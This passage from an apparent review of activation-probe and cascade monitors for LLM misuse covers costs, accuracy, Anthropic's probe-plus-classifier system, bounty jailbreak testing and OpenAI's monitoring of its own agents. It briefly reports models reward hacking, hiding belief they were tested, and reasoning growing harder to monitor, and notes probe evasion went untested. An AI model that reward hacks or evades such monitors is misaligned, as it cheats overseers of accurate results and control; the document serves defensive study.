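Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used their largest classifier as the second stage. Putting either the moving-average probe or the retrained layer in front of it cut the compute to less than a tenth without a significant loss of accuracy. The retrained layer was generally the better first stage, but the probe was best when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the main model's compute. Some cascades were slightly more accurate than the largest classifier alone, which the researchers attribute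 to the stages making different mistakes.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds instead of one. The probe dismisses prompts with low scores, flags those with high scores, and asks the judge only about those in between:

- score at or below t₁: harmless
- score between t₁ and t₂: the judge decides
- score at or above t₂: harmful

A cascade in which a probe passes only some prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash also avoids paying for a second check on obvious attacks. It had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Error was lowest when the probe passed on 8% of prompts according to the main chart, or about 3% according to an appendix. Passing on more made the results worse, because the second model's answer then replaced the probe's in cases where the probe was more reliable. Flash was a better second stage than the more expensive Pro at every level of spending.

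The size of this improvement is uncertain. Most points on the cost curve have overlapping error ranges, and the researchers warn against reading much into their order. They also found the best point by trying many thresholds on the test data. They consider this harmless because they varied only one quantity, but it makes the lowest error slightly lower than an operator should expect. The evidence that a cascade costs much less than a judge is much stronger than the evidence that it is more accurate.

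In the high-stakes study, the system sent the conversations with probe scores closest to the median to a second detector and averaged the two detectors' scores. Sending 40% of conversations to the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B gave the same AUROC as running that classifier on all of them. No cascade beat the prompted Llama 3.3 70B, though some came close with much less computation.

Using the median suits the study's test sets, where half of the conversations are high-stakes and the median falls near the boundary between the two groups. In a service where one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, the median conversation would be ordinary. The probe would then send ordinary conversations to the second stage instead of the doubtful ones, so an operator would have to choose thresholds based on realistic traffic.

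Companies already use such cascades. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one that checks the company's internal traffic first with activation probes and then with a model-based reviewer. Determined attackers still get past every method tested, including the cascades.

### Training a probe on a million labelled passages

The probes described so far were trained on a few thousand to 70,000 examples. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) used about a million. Its probe reads the activations of Beam, a large model from Reflection AI, while Beam works as an agent that writes code and runs tools. The sessions are long, with a median of about 19,000 tokens.

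A language model divided each session into passages, such as a single request or action, and labelled each passage by answering a fixed series of questions about the company's policy. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a memory that it updates at each token, so its score for a passage can depend on what came earlier in the session.

The researchers compared it with three LLM judges, including Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They set all the thresholds on separate validation data so that each detector would flag at most 1% or at most 5% of harmless sessions:

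| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught (5% setting) | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged (5% setting) | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful sessions caught (5% setting) | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged (5% setting) | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Harmful sessions caught (1% setting) | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless sessions flagged (1% setting) | 1.0% | 1.2% |

The probe's lead of 20 percentage points on harmful passages overstates its advantage, because the probe also flagged more harmless passages. On whole sessions, the false positive rates are almost equal, and the probe leads by only 1.5 points at the 5% setting. But at the stricter setting, it leads Kimi K3 by 15 points and the best judge, GLM-5.3 Flash, by 7 points. This result is important because probes usually do worst at low false positive rates.

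Many of the probe's apparent false alarms on passages may be correct. The probe flagged 21% of the passages labeled harmless in harmful sessions, but only 0.8% of passages in sessions that were harmless throughout. When the researchers read some of the flagged passages from harmful sessions, many seemed harmful, so the labels were probably wrong.

The probe did worse on data unlike the long sessions it was trained on. On 1,000 isolated harmful requests and 750 harmless security questions, all three judges outperformed the probe at false positive rates below 10%. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged about 18 (0.56%) at the 5% setting, while Kimi K3 flagged one. That comparison slightly favours the judges because they gave each session a single score, while the probe could raise an alarm at any token.

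The comparison also doesn't meet the first condition for fairness. The probe was trained on a million labels based on one interpretation of the company's policy, while the judges had only a prompt and a single attempt at each passage. Alfano and colleagues point out that their probe can therefore beat these judges without being better than the slower process that labelled its training data. They did not fine-tune a text classifier on the same million passages. Without that comparison, the result shows that a well-trained probe can beat a general-purpose judge at the task the probe was trained for, but not that activations are a better source of evidence than text.

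Accuracy rose with more training data and showed no clear sign of levelling off at a million passages. With 10,000 passages, a simpler probe without memory did about as well as the final design, which was more accurate only with larger training sets. Studies with small training sets may therefore underestimate how accurate more complex probes can be.

### Costs beyond arithmetic

This probe adds only roughly 0.0015% to the number of operations Beam performs, since Beam uses about 23 billion parameters for each token. Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe in working server software, holding back each token until its score was ready.

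When Beam ran on four graphics processors with 64 simultaneous users, adding the probe to one of those processors cut output by 4.8% and raised the median wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds. The slowdown is thousands of times larger than expected from the operation count, because the system has to move activations to the probe, schedule its work and wait for the result.

Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss to 0.6%. But the service then needs five processors instead of four, so output per processor falls by about 20%. An operator with many copies of the model might let them share one probe processor, which would reduce the extra hardware needed per copy.

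Even 4.8% is low compared with the added cost of a text classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the service. A small text classifier need not delay the reply, though, because it can process the prompt at the same time as the main model. A suffix probe or a retrained layer may delay it slightly, because the main model has to do extra processing first.

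When the reply has to be checked as well as the prompt, a probe can score each new token using activations the model has just produced, while a separate classifier has to run its own computation on that token. If the classifier checks only finished passages, harmful text may already have reached the user, unless the service holds the reply back.

A company has to retrain the probe for each new chatbot. If it handles billions of tokens a day, retraining costs little compared with running a second large model. A small service that changes models every few months may spend less on a text classifier.

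## How are internal detectors used in running services?

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, is one of the most detailed accounts of an internal detector in a large service. The system it describes guards the chatbot Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version of these safeguards was hard to use widely because it added about 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

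### A probe backed by a text classifier

The older design had one text classifier for the prompt and another for the response. The second did not receive the prompt, so it could miss a response whose harmful meaning depended on the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first replaced both with an exchange classifier, a single text classifier that checks the prompt and then the whole exchange repeatedly as the response grows. This made the safeguard harder to defeat but took 50% more computation.

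They then cut the cost in two steps. The first was a cascade in which a small text classifier checked everything and passed about 10% of traffic to one three times its size. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that. In the second step, a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's own activations took the small classifier's place. The probe costs almost nothing and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the total falls to about 0.055 units, an eighth of the previous figure.

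The final system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Only part of this reduction comes from the probe, because a newer model and more efficient software had already cut the compute needed to run the larger text classifier to about a third.

That classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, does not overrule the probe. The system combines their scores:

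final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

These are the scores before the logistic function, so they can be any positive or negative number. Suppose the alarm threshold is 0 and the probe gives an exchange a score of 2. If the classifier gives it −4, the final score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7 and the response continues. If the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and the system stops the response, although the classifier's score alone is below the threshold.

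### Why the two scores work better together

The researchers tested combinations of detectors on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people who had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. None of these people had contributed to the training data. The researchers set the threshold for each detector or combination so that it would refuse 0.1% of the WildChat conversations.

A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through fewer attacks than the small text classifier and almost as few as the Haiku classifier. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked much better than using either alone, while combining the two text classifiers cost more and helped only modestly.

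Averaging helps most when detectors miss different attacks. Suppose the Haiku classifier gives an attack a score of −1, just below the threshold. If a second detector also gives it −1, the average is still −1 and the attack succeeds. If the second detector gives it 3, the average is 1 and the system catches it.

The researchers measured how far the detectors agreed using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two detectors rank the exchanges in the same order, from least to most suspicious, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two text classifiers. The probe therefore seems to respond to signs of harm that the text classifiers miss, even though all three were trained on the same set of exchanges.

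This evidence is indirect because the correlation covers the whole ranking, not just the missed attacks. Besides taking a different input, the probe draws on a larger model than the text classifiers do. A text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4 might also make different mistakes from the Haiku classifier, but the researchers did not test that pair. They chose the best weights for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results for every combination, though equal weights did nearly as well for the pairs that included the probe.

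### Refusals and attacks in practice

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, in which it scored real traffic without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe sent 5.5% of traffic to a second check, so about one in 110 of its alarms ended in a flag. This many false alarms is acceptable because each one only triggers the second check.

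The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the first version. But most of that improvement came before the probe, as the results for the four systems in the study show:

| System | Computation, relative to the older design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
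| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Two systems that were more expensive to run refused slightly less traffic than the one with the probe. Out of a million queries, the cascade of text classifiers would refuse about 360 and the probe system about 500. The systems guarded different Claude models at different times, so differences in traffic may explain part of the gap. The probe may also contribute, because the researchers found that it flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Such errors would mostly affect students and researchers in chemistry and biology. The paper does not report how many of the flagged queries were harmful and how many were harmless.

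Anthropic tested the system by offering rewards of up to $35,000 for ways around it. Anthropic counted a method as a serious weakness if the method drew answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the probe system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one such method, but none that worked on all eight questions.

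The probe system has the lowest rate in the table, but the rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 weaknesses. If the probe system were exactly as weak as the cascade of text classifiers, testers would be expected to find

198 × 0.0088 ≈ 1.7

weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. Treating the attempts as independent, they would find one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the rate for the oldest design, they would do so about 12% of the time. The test is therefore good evidence that the system stays about as robust at a small fraction of the cost, and weaker evidence that it is more robust. Experts working outside the reward programme did defeat the cascade of text classifiers on all the questions, with substantial effort and automated tools.

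Automated testing could provide larger samples. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic has built an automated system for finding weaknesses and compared it with the reward programmes run on the company's biological-weapons classifiers between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to find at least as much as all the human participants combined, and Anthropic marked this goal as completed in October.

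### Access to the model and keeping up with it

Anthropic can add a probe to Claude because it runs the model itself. A business that pays to use a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, normally receives only the output, so it has to rely on the developer's safeguards, switch to an open model, or read the activations of another model.

Outside researchers also can't run probes on a closed model without the developer's cooperation. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) tested probes on three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It found reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task by cheating, in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. It reports that the probes caught cases that LLM judges missed when they read the models' written reasoning.

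Rakuten runs a second model, a sidecar, just for its activations, which is one option when a service cannot access the activations of its main chatbot. A sidecar can detect personal data, such as an address, because the data is in the text whichever model processes it. But a sidecar's activations cannot show how the main chatbot represents a user or whether the chatbot is about to refuse a request.

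When the chatbot changes, the operator can run the same labelled texts through the new model and fit new probe weights. This does not have to take much data. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used about a quarter of their exchanges and found that using more did not help. An old probe sometimes still works, as it did on the distilled models Tsatsos tested, but it then needs a new threshold.

Compressing a model can affect a detector. Operators often store each weight in four bits instead of 16 to save memory. *AASE* (2026), which tested probes on seven models, reports that this barely reduced the separation between the classes. But MULI, which reads the probabilities of the first output token, lost more than half its recall when Hu and colleagues compressed Llama 2. The two results are hard to compare because the separation between classes can stay large while recall at a very low false positive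 rate falls. An operator would need to measure recall at the threshold the service uses.

A change of policy can also force an operator to retrain its detectors. *GAVEL* criticises existing activation monitors for poor precision and limited flexibility, and proposes detecting smaller elements, such as "making a threat" and "payment processing", that an operator can combine into rules. A rule against extortion, for example, might require both. The operator could write a new rule without training a new detector if the existing elements covered it.

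### Fitting a probe into the serving software

The software that runs a chatbot processes many conversations at once and depends on shortcuts for its speed. One is to record the operations that produce a token and replay them, so that the main processor does not have to start each one separately. Many research tools for reading activations prevent this replay because they insert their own code between the layers.

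Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) found in *ORIGAMI* that changing the activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B raised the average time between tokens by 154% with the research tool NNsight and by 443% with TransformerLens. Their own system, OrigaMI, builds the extra operations into the recorded sequence, and the same change raised the time by 1.2%. OrigaMI had a similarly large advantage over the older tools when reading activations with a probe.

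In tests on open models with up to 123 billion parameters, nine programs that read or change a model's internal values reduced the number of tokens processed per second by 1.84% on average. A probe on a single layer was among the programs that slowed the model least. Running six programs at once reduced speed by 9.7%. The probe of Alfano and colleagues reduced output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors, perhaps partly because their system held back each token until its score was ready. OrigaMI copies scores out without making the model wait, so an operator who wants to block a harmful token before the user sees it might face a larger slowdown.

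Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) use much more computing time and memory. An SAE on one layer increased the average time between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, and SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8%. They also take up memory that the server needs for conversations. On Llama 3.1 70B, five SAEs occupied 11.5 gigabytes on each of four graphics processors, and the server could handle only about 35 requests at once instead of 50. An operator choosing between an SAE probe and a probe on raw activations has to consider speed and memory use as well as accuracy.

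Some detectors, such as the one Popovič and Färber use to find where a name begins, read attention weights, but modern serving software computes attention in small blocks and never stores the weights. Recomputing them reduced the number of tokens per second by 19.9%. Blum and colleagues modified the attention code to save only weights above a chosen threshold, which cut the slowdown to 5.2%.

OrigaMI also lets an operator switch a detector on or off in microseconds. Without it, a server running at full speed has to be restarted to change detectors, which takes 28 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B and about a minute for larger models. However, OrigaMI is a prototype. Developers have to mark by hand where each new model design exposes its activations. The software also does not strictly separate the memory of different detectors, and a commercial service would need that separation, according to the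 OrigaMI paper.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found in tests that bugs in the software around a classifier could let harmful requests through, however good the classifier was. They recommend testing the complete service as well as the classifier.

### Deployment in late 2026

By late 2026, several large AI companies had described probes in their services or internal monitoring. Kramár and colleagues report that Google has put probes for detecting misuse into versions of Gemini that the public uses. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares that work with Anthropic's. Anthropic's probe covers both the prompt and the response, while Google's covers only the prompt. According to the comparison, neither study tested whether a model could learn during training to evade its probe.

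OpenAI also uses probes to monitor its own AI agents. According to its October 2026 account, the probes and a model-based reviewer are followed by an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond. The monitoring is meant to catch unauthorised behaviour by the agents, so a probe for toxic language would be of little use.

Anthropic has also introduced a method that reuses the model's earlier computation without training a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking it to assess the conversation's safety. Claude then writes whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The server has already stored the model's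 intermediate results for the conversation, so it needs to process only the instruction and the brief answer. A suffix probe also reuses these stored results, but reads an activation instead of generating text.

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger LLM judge had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the judge, which can be wrong. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false alarms, so the method is better suited to choosing conversations for review than to blocking them. It also runs only after Claude has responded. Anthropic has used it since June 2026, and Zhang, Xia and colleagues report that it uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

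Methods that rely on what a model writes may become less dependable as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

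Researchers can also translate activations into text. One way to do this is with a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. It resembles an SAE, but a written description takes the place of the list of features:

1. One copy of the language model receives an activation and writes a description of it.
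2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training adjusts both copies to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.

Unlike a probe, this method needs no labels or target chosen in advance. The descriptions can include a user's gender or occupation when the context suggests it, so the method raises the same privacy problems as user probes. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not write this down. The researchers checked their findings with other methods.

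That check is necessary because training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, even if some of their statements are false. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that the descriptions contain invented details, but that general themes and recurring claims are more trustworthy. The results also depend on the layer. Each description can take hundreds of tokens, and writing 300 tokens with a copy of the model takes roughly 300 times as much computation as the model used to process the token being described. An operator could practically describe only a small sample of activations, whereas a linear probe can score every token.
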